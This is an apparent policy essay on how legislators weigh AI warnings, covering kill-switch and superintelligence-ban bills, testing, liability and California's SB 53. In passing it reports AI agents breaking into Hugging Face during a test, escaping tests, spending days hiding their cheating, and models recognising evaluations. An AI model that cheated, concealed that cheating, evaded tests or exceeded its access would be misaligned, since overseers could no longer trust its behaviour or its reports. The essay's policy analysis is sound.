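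thezvi argues that the companies can't be using fear as marketing, because they discourage their employees from talking about extinction and some staff resign so that they can speak. This is a fair reply to the idea that every warning is a sales pitch. But a company might also want to control the message, letting its chief executive talk about danger in carefully chosen words while its researchers stay quiet.

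All these speakers have interests, and so do the people who disagree with them:

| Speaker | Possible interest | What a legislator could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Company leader | Investment, contracts, rules that suit the company | Would your proposal cost your company anything? |
| Former employee | Shares, a new career, a dispute with the old employer | What did you see yourself, and what are you predicting? |
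| Academic | Grants, reputation, a theory to defend | Can other researchers check the data? |
| Funded campaigner | Donations that depend on the cause | What evidence would make you less worried? |
| Industry lobbyist | Clients who want fewer rules, or rules for others | Who pays you, and which rules would they accept? |

Miotti's account of ControlAI's achievements ends by inviting donors to get in touch. Guilmain had mixed interests, because new AI laws would bring him work but many of his clients would probably prefer fewer laws. He told the Canadian committee that he was speaking only for himself.

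Commercial interests sometimes support regulation. In 2019 Idaho became the first American state to pass a law on algorithms that help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The law's main supporters included the American Bail Coalition. Its members stood to gain from the law because they lose business if fewer defendants need bail, but the coalition was right that the public could not see how the algorithms worked.

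### Harm now and harm later

People who work on bias, deepfakes or surveillance often object that talk of future upheaval distracts legislators from harms that AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 editorial in *Nature* took this view and called narratives about existential risk fearmongering. The best version of the objection is that legislators have limited time and money, so a committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend it on benefit claimants whom an algorithm has wrongly rejected.

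*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection into steps. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI seem powerful, this attracts investment, and the investment draws attention away from present harms. Each step could be wrong. For instance, ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, in which case suppressing the talk would not have prevented the investment.

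The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI threatening humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated different effects of AI.

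The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not make people less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which participants in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. In the first experiment, the headlines even slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms.

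The second experiment had one contrary result. People who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Together the experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals stop caring about present harms.

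But the participants could worry about both kinds of harm without having to prioritize, while a legislature has to choose what goes on its agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the findings leave open how existential warnings affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Someone could study this by counting hearings, staff hours and bills on present harms before and after September 2026.

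The Lords debates offer a small piece of evidence that legislators can still raise other concerns in a debate about controlling AI. The first debate was about whether AI would remain "safe and controllable", but peers also discussed talking teddy bears, dependence on American software and the use of AI to predict floods, though each speaker had only a few minutes. Some raised these subjects because they thought them more pressing than superintelligence.

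Policymakers can also focus on present harms instead of future ones. In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. None of these requests directly concerns the loss of control over advanced models.

In July 2025 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued that more urgent risks should come first, partly because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician. That reason is out of date, since by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research work by the company's own estimate. The rest of the argument still holds for anyone who thinks a certain harm today matters more than an uncertain one later. (Brookings discloses that Meta is one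 of its donors.)

Campaigners may do better to start with present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public pressure (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). Ten months later, Coxon's warning drew more than 100 million views, but it is too soon to know whether the pressure will last.

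A witness can answer the distraction objection by asking for mandatory incident reporting, which would cover both chatbots that harm teenagers and agents that break into other companies' computers.

### The race with China

On 13 September 2026 the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, warned on CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted members to talk to AI executives instead. Three of those executives, Amodei, Altman and Musk, had called for slowing down the day before.

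Lord Markham, a Conservative, had developed the objection further in the Lords. North Korea acquired nuclear weapons even though they require enormous facilities that other countries can watch. Markham thought superintelligence would need fewer resources and be easier to hide, and that whoever built it first would probably take everything. He therefore worried more about a moratorium that only Western countries obeyed than about developing superintelligence at home.

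But a small group probably could not build the first superintelligence in secret, because advanced models need data centres and scarce chips. Lord Goldsmith, also a Conservative, had mentioned both three weeks earlier. Markham's point would be stronger if training became much cheaper or someone stole a finished model. It also applies better to China than to North Korea, because China has large AI companies.

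Senators discussed competition with China at the hearing on 30 September, according to Liu. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put America at a disadvantage if China didn't do the same. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue AI agents "go crazy" in its economy.

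Gallego's reply is convincing about how China would use AI, because the Chinese government has strong reasons to prevent agents from acting without permission. The reply is less convincing about research, since a government can restrict the public's use of AI while its laboratories work as fast as they can. To judge whether China restrains research too, senators would need evidence on what Chinese developers test and whether their government has ever made them delay a model.

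The speed of AI progress sharpens this disagreement. Suppose America paused for six months while a Chinese company with equally good models continued at the latest pace METR has measured. By the end, the Chinese models could handle tasks about three times as long as the American models could. At the older doubling time of seven months, the ratio would be about 1.8. People who expect fast change therefore have more reason to fear both a pause that only one country observes and a race without safeguards.

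Supporters of a pause mostly want an international agreement, which would answer Ernst's objection if other countries kept to it. Bourgon told the Canadian committee that one country slowing down alone would not help much. He wanted governments to work now on the ability to verify and enforce limits, in case they later agreed to use them. In the Lords, Hunt cited the nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention as agreements that countries had reached in difficult times.

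Clement-Jones also cited the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and said that every country signed it within two years. It took effect quickly, in 1989, but the last countries did not ratify it until 2009. It is still an encouraging precedent. However, factories could switch to other chemicals, and countries that want superintelligence may not accept a substitute. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but expected no progress while Trump was president.

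The China objection is much weaker against measures that hardly slow anyone down. Ernst herself wanted stronger safeguards alongside continued development. Requiring a company to report that its agents have escaped from a test would probably take a few days of staff time without losing the company its lead over China. A witness who hears this objection should ask which measure the member has in mind. Shor's polling suggests that such measures can keep voters' support despite the objection, since large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action even after hearing about the risk from China.

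### Laws made in alarm

Johnson also told members not to panic. Guilmain gave Canadian legislators more detailed reasons for patience. The final version of Canada's abandoned Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was 20 pages long and referred to future regulations at least 70 times, so even if Parliament had passed it, nobody would have known what it required. The European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2024, and by November 2025 the EU was proposing to delay and simplify parts of it.

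To show the burden on small companies, Guilmain imagined a CrossFit gym in the Quebec town of Saint-Louis-du-Ha! Ha! that wanted to use AI to correct its members' movements. Under the European law, he said, the owner might need compliance assessments, written procedures and an incident register. He probably overstated this, because the law's heaviest duties apply to uses such as hiring and policing. But the owner may still have to pay a lawyer to learn that few duties apply to the gym.

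The objection is weaker against rules for the few companies that train the most advanced models. Bourgon told the same committee that Canada could keep chatbots, self-driving cars and AI for drug discovery, and that only the race to exceed humans in every way had to stop. Guilmain answered that he could not define superintelligence and asked how Parliament could put a moratorium on it. Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives in the Lords, argued that without an agreed definition of AGI, regulation would always lag behind.

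Baroness Harding, another Conservative, suggested a British precedent for making rules early. In the early 1980s a committee under Mary Warnock proposed banning experiments on human embryos more than 14 days old. At the time, scientists could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days, so the limit came well before anyone could break it, and it lasted 40 years. Hunt later used the same example.

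The Warnock committee shows that legislators can prepare for a technology calmly, before a crisis. Its 14-day limit also supports Guilmain's point about definitions, because anyone can count days. An equally simple limit for AI would have to use something inspectors can measure, and researchers have not agreed on what that should be.

In a 2023 statement, Omaar argued against alarm by comparing fears about AI to fears about the Large Hadron Collider. Before the collider began operating in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and Omaar said it would have been wrong to stop physics research because of that fear. But physicists had evidence that the collider was safe, since cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it, and nobody can run a similar check on superintelligence.

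In the statement to senators, Omaar still proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which would develop tests for AGI, watch for signs of it and decide in advance whom to notify. It would be useful whether AGI arrived in three years or 30. In the Lords, Harding and Lord Tarassenko wanted a commission like Warnock's to consider what AI should be allowed to do.

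Waiting also has drawbacks. Guilmain mentioned that Quebec took five years to update its data protection law in response to the one the EU adopted in 2016. Even at METR's older doubling time of seven months, the length of software tasks that AI can handle would grow about 380-fold in five years, so a law written at the start of that period could easily address outdated systems by the end.

So far, Congress has moved slowly. When Johnson warned against an emergency session, the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign. Twelve weeks later, after an election partly shaped by the issue of AI, members still hadn't agreed on what a bill should contain. The danger of hasty lawmaking would grow after an incident that hurt many people, which is a reason to debate proposals beforehand.

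### Where the parties differ

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states between late 2021 and early 2022. About 2% of those invited replied, and Republicans were somewhat overrepresented. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so the answers show what legislators thought before AI became a party issue.

Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on the need to act. Overall, 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously. The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

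Democrats and Republicans disagreed about what governments should do. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight or self-regulation, and they were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support giving government more capacity and expertise in AI. A witness who persuades a Republican legislator that AI is moving fast may therefore still lose that legislator's vote by proposing a large new agency.

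Legislators also differed by party over whom to trust on AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, while Democrats gave more weight to academics, the federal government and international bodies. On specific questions, though, the parties ranked academics about equally, second on ethics and third on security. This is some evidence that an academic can reach both parties more easily than a company or an advocacy group can.

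Jacobson and colleagues found the same pattern in four state laws. In Idaho, opponents of a bill on pretrial algorithms disputed that the tools were racially biased. Its Republican sponsor dropped the requirement to prove the tools were free of bias but kept the requirement for openness, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Colorado, the insurance industry and civil rights groups fought about racial discrimination over a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI, which passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican support after six academics testified for it.

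Four laws are too few to prove that academics or careful wording caused their success. The compromise in Idaho also had a drawback, because a defendant can now read how an algorithm works but has no guarantee that the algorithm is fair.

By autumn 2026, Congress was divided within the parties as well as between them. Among Republicans, Luna wanted a special session and Johnson opposed it. Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, wanted to ban superintelligence, while others in the party preferred safety reviews or compulsory reporting. An observer quoted by thezvi described the hearing on 30 September as "extremely bipartisan", with nearly every senator already familiar with the Hugging Face incident. But the observer was sympathetic to the witnesses, and the few senators on a subcommittee that chose this subject may care about it more than most senators do. Jacobson and colleagues warn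 that early agreement on mild rules can hide a deeper disagreement, as in Illinois, where in 2019 both parties supported telling job applicants about AI, but two years later some Republicans opposed collecting data on applicants' race.

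## Turning a warning into a decision

Halfway through a briefing on superintelligence, a British parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now mentions possible next steps earlier in briefings, so that the subject doesn't seem hopeless or irrelevant to the legislator's job. A legislator can question a minister, sponsor a bill or vote for funding, but cannot slow down an AI company alone.

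### Steering a technology before anyone understands it

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course fairly easily but know too little about its effects to choose the right change. By the time the harm is obvious, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1910 a city could have planned its suburbs around trams, but few people could have foreseen what cars would do to its air and streets.

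If AI improves quickly, legislators have less time between the first good evidence of a harm and the point when businesses rely on the system that causes it. Congress's procedures are poorly suited to short deadlines. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft AI bill that would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split it up. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that 11 of the pieces cleared committee in July but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

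A Congress lasts two years. In that time, the length of software tasks AI can handle would grow about 100-fold at METR's latest pace, or 11-fold at the older doubling time of seven months. People who expect slow change can reply that many laws only have to keep up with the employers and hospitals that use AI, which change much more slowly than the models do.

### Seven requests and what each one assumes

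Fast change does not by itself justify any particular law. Adam Thierer told Congress that AI could help fuel broad-based economic growth and asked it to hold off on burdensome new rules, while Bernie Sanders fears that AI could soon escape human control and wants to ban superintelligence. Each position depends on at least one other premise, which legislators can question even if they accept the claims about speed.

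| Request | What else has to be true | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thierer: a pause on burdensome new AI rules | Rules would cost more in lost benefits than they prevent in harm | No federal pause |
| Painter: public reporting on capabilities, safeguards and incidents | Companies won't volunteer enough, and somebody will act on the reports | Narrow laws in three states, federal bill in committee |
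| Hobbhahn: independent testing throughout development | Tests can find dangerous behaviour, and companies can't ignore the results | Voluntary pledge, federal bill in committee |
| Kokotajlo: less computing power for AI research | Automated research is too dangerous to rush, and inspectors can tell it from other computing | Proposal only |
| Hawley: liability for harm | The prospect of paying makes companies careful in time | No federal law |
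| AI Kill Switch Act | Somebody notices a loss of control while a shutdown can still work | In a House committee |
| Sanders and Casar: a ban on superintelligence | Nobody can make it safe soon, and regulators can recognise it before it exists | Unveiled in September, unlikely to pass |

Thierer's premise is that people lose out when AI is delayed. According to the R Street Institute, he told the Joint Economic Committee in 2024 that heart disease kills 800,000 Americans a year and cancer 600,000, and that about 100 people die on the roads every day, mostly through human error. These figures show how much good AI might do, but not how much of that good new rules would delay. Thierer also said he had no problem with existing licensing for medicine and driverless cars, the fields his examples came from. His stronger evidence was the 754 AI bills then pending across the country, 642 of them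 in the states, because a small company might struggle to comply with dozens of different laws.

Congress failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes. The idea returned in the June 2026 draft, which would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build models. At METR's latest pace, the length of tasks AI can complete would double ten times in three years, growing about a thousandfold. Anyone who wants a moratorium that long because AI is moving fast should therefore also say what would end it early.

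The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, includes the reporting Painter requested and the testing Hobbhahn requested. It would require companies that train the most capable models to report incidents and submit to independent review. OpenAI supports the bill.

The premise that tests work is less certain than it sounds. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told KPBS that it is very hard to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). At the September hearing where Hobbhahn asked for more testing, Kokotajlo told senators that models increasingly know when people are evaluating them, so their behaviour in tests will soon provide almost no evidence about how they will behave in new situations. Hobbhahn acknowledged a related problem. Liu reports that when a senator asked how far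 AI was from reasoning in a form that people can't clearly interpret, he answered "Minus 12 months", meaning that it had already happened.

Tests can still be worth requiring, because finding a dangerous ability is good evidence even if finding nothing is not. But somebody has to act on the result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that outside testers can't change what companies do "without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). California's new laws on AI auditors don't supply those tools. They regulate who may carry out an audit, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that they don't require any developer to get one.

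Kokotajlo suggested cutting the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on AI research and development from around half to, say, 10%. That would leave a fifth as much for research. But if a company's total computing power doubled every year, the amount for research would return to its old level in a little over two years, so the cap would do little more than delay AI research. It would also be hard to enforce. Kokotajlo wants some of the freed computing power to go to safety research, which also involves training and testing models, so a company could easily label the same experiment as either kind of research.

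Hawley summarised his proposal as "if you break it, you pay for it". At the same hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged legislators to consider strict liability when AI agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that a company was careless. Legislators can impose liability without forecasting AI's pace, but it may come too late. Courts take years, and a company in a close race may accept the risk of being sued after it has won. In an early test of existing law, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on 29 September over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

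The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have 15 days to report an incident and could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill might not have applied to that incident, because the break-in began in a test and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in also involved an unreleased model, and the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others. Those systems must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. If that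 threshold applies to each model separately, a new model could be exempt during its first months, when people know least about it. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January.

Violating the Sanders and Casar ban on superintelligence could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), so the bill's definition matters a great deal. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The best models already beat most people on many tests, so prosecutors and companies could argue for years about "most domains". A direct test of whether a system could overthrow a government would be unsafe. Supporters can answer that the bill would also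 pause advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety rules, so developers would not have to guess in the meantime where the line was.

The election in November improved the prospects for some of these requests more than others. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and favours strict limits on AI. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto by President Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to join them. Wiblin thinks incident reporting and kill switches might get that much support, but stronger rules would not at today's level of concern. Congress could also attach a measure to a bill the president would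 find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Legislators can often agree on a cheap precaution without agreeing on how fast AI will improve. Meteorologists use a simple rule for such decisions, for instance when a town has to decide whether to salt the roads before a possible frost. If preparing costs C, would avoid a loss of L, and the harm has probability p, then not preparing costs pL on average. Preparing is worthwhile if C is less than pL, or

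p > C/L

If the cost is 1 and the avoidable loss is 20, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

Suppose a state could spend $1 million on backup systems for its hospitals, and the backups would prevent $20 million of damage if an AI-assisted cyberattack occurred. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 5%, which is $1 million divided by $20 million. A legislator who puts the chance at 50% and one who puts it at 10% should therefore both vote for the money, while one who puts it at 2% should vote against it, because the expected saving is only $400,000. The calculation counts only the damage that the backups would prevent, so if they prevented half as much, the threshold would rise to 10%.

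The rule is much less helpful for expensive measures. If the cost were 10 instead of 1, the threshold would be 50%, and the vote would depend on the forecasts that experts disagree about most. The rule also leaves out whether a mistake can be undone. A legislature can repeal a reporting requirement, but it can't recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded, and researchers who leave for another country during a long pause may not come back.

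Members may disagree even more about the loss than about the odds. With a cost of 1, someone who puts the loss at 5 needs a 20% chance to justify preparing, while someone who puts it at 200 needs only 0.5%. For human extinction, some people would put the loss so high that almost any probability would justify almost any cost. The rule's result then depends almost entirely on the assumed loss. The rule also leaves out harm the precaution itself might do, such as the risk that a pause in one country lets a less careful rival take the lead.

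Nor does the rule say whether to act now or wait for better information. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and a year of research would settle the question. Acting now costs 1. If there is still time to act after the research, waiting costs 1 only if the danger turns out to be real, or 0.1 on average. But the harm might come first. If q is the chance that a real danger strikes within the year, the average cost of waiting is

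0.1 × [(1 − q) × 1 + q × 20]

This equals 1 when q is about 47%. Below that, waiting is better. If the danger has a 30% chance of being real, the break-even point falls to about 12%. Evidence about the speed of AI progress therefore matters most here, because faster progress makes the research more likely to finish too late. Research rarely settles a question completely in a year, so waiting is less attractive in practice than in this example.

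### Laws for an uncertain pace

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A legislature can apply this to AI by writing duties that start only when AI reaches a certain level, setting dates for reviewing the law, requiring companies to report what they find, and letting officials update the details.

Triggers let members agree on a response without first agreeing on a date. METR recommended this approach to the White House, proposing that the government prepare to require stronger information security above some threshold of capability and outside oversight above some threshold of scale. Scale is easier to measure than capability, but computing power is a poor guide to danger over time. If algorithms become twice as efficient each year, as Amodei estimated in 2023, developers can train an equally capable model a year later with half the computing power, and that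 model may fall below the threshold. Triggers based on capability avoid this problem but depend on tests, and a company may test less thoroughly if a bad result brings new duties.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, combines most of these methods. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a safety plan and, by default every three months, send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. All developers of covered models must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

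The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of covered models and developers and recommend any changes by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025). The reviews should help with the fixed computing threshold, which more and more models may cross as chips improve. But the first is due 15 months after the signing, and at METR's latest pace, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 18-fold in that time. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass.

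The reporting duty has a bigger gap. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under SB 53 or the similar laws in New York and Illinois. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before METR found that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating. That finding makes deception easier to prove, but a company could still dispute the increase in risk.

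A company would therefore have to analyse an incident in some depth before knowing whether it had to report it, although reporting is meant to get incidents analysed. Even then, the report needs little more than a date, a reason and a short description. Arnold and Llerena recommend a lower threshold for simple reports and want regulators to be able to adjust the details as they learn which incidents matter.

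Congress could also let an official decide when to intervene. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An official can act in days, while a new law takes months or years. But an official could also use this power to punish a company the government dislikes, or never use it. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", so a secretary he appointed might need very strong evidence before stopping a company. Congress could limit both dangers by requiring the secretary to publish a response whenever an independent evaluator reports a serious risk, and by making each suspension expire after, say, 60 days unless a court extends it.

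### Judging whether the message got through

García Martínez calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" that legislators understand an issue and care about it. By that measure ControlAI has done well, since nearly half the previously uncommitted politicians it met went on to sign its statement. But a signature shows willingness to be associated with a cause more than it shows understanding. Trump, for example, has endorsed superintelligence before the United Nations and ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. He said "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, which suggests he didn't know that "superintelligence" has a specific meaning.

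An expert could check whether a briefing improved understanding by calling the office a month later and asking an aide to explain what has been doubling, what evidence would show the warning was wrong, and what the proposed bill would do. A member who can answer these questions and still votes against the bill has understood the message but disagrees with the request. An expert who came to inform Congress should not count that as a failure, though a campaign reasonably would.

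Public statements often fail to become laws. Chuck Schumer's forums in 2023 led to a report the next year that recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI over three years, but Boston 25 News reports that Congress has done little to follow up. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) partly blames holding the forums in private, because neither the press nor the public learned why Congress needed to act. Hickok and Rotenberg had opposed private forums from the start. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Public hearings haven't produced a federal law on the most advanced models either, so secrecy was probably not the main obstacle.

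Bills are a better sign of commitment than statements because somebody has to draft them and defend the details, but most die in committee. Even a law may achieve little. One way to judge SB 53 would be to count the incidents that California learned about only because a company had to report them. Kokotajlo offered senators a similar way to test any promise by companies to slow down, which is to check whether measurements of how much AI research they have automated rise more slowly.
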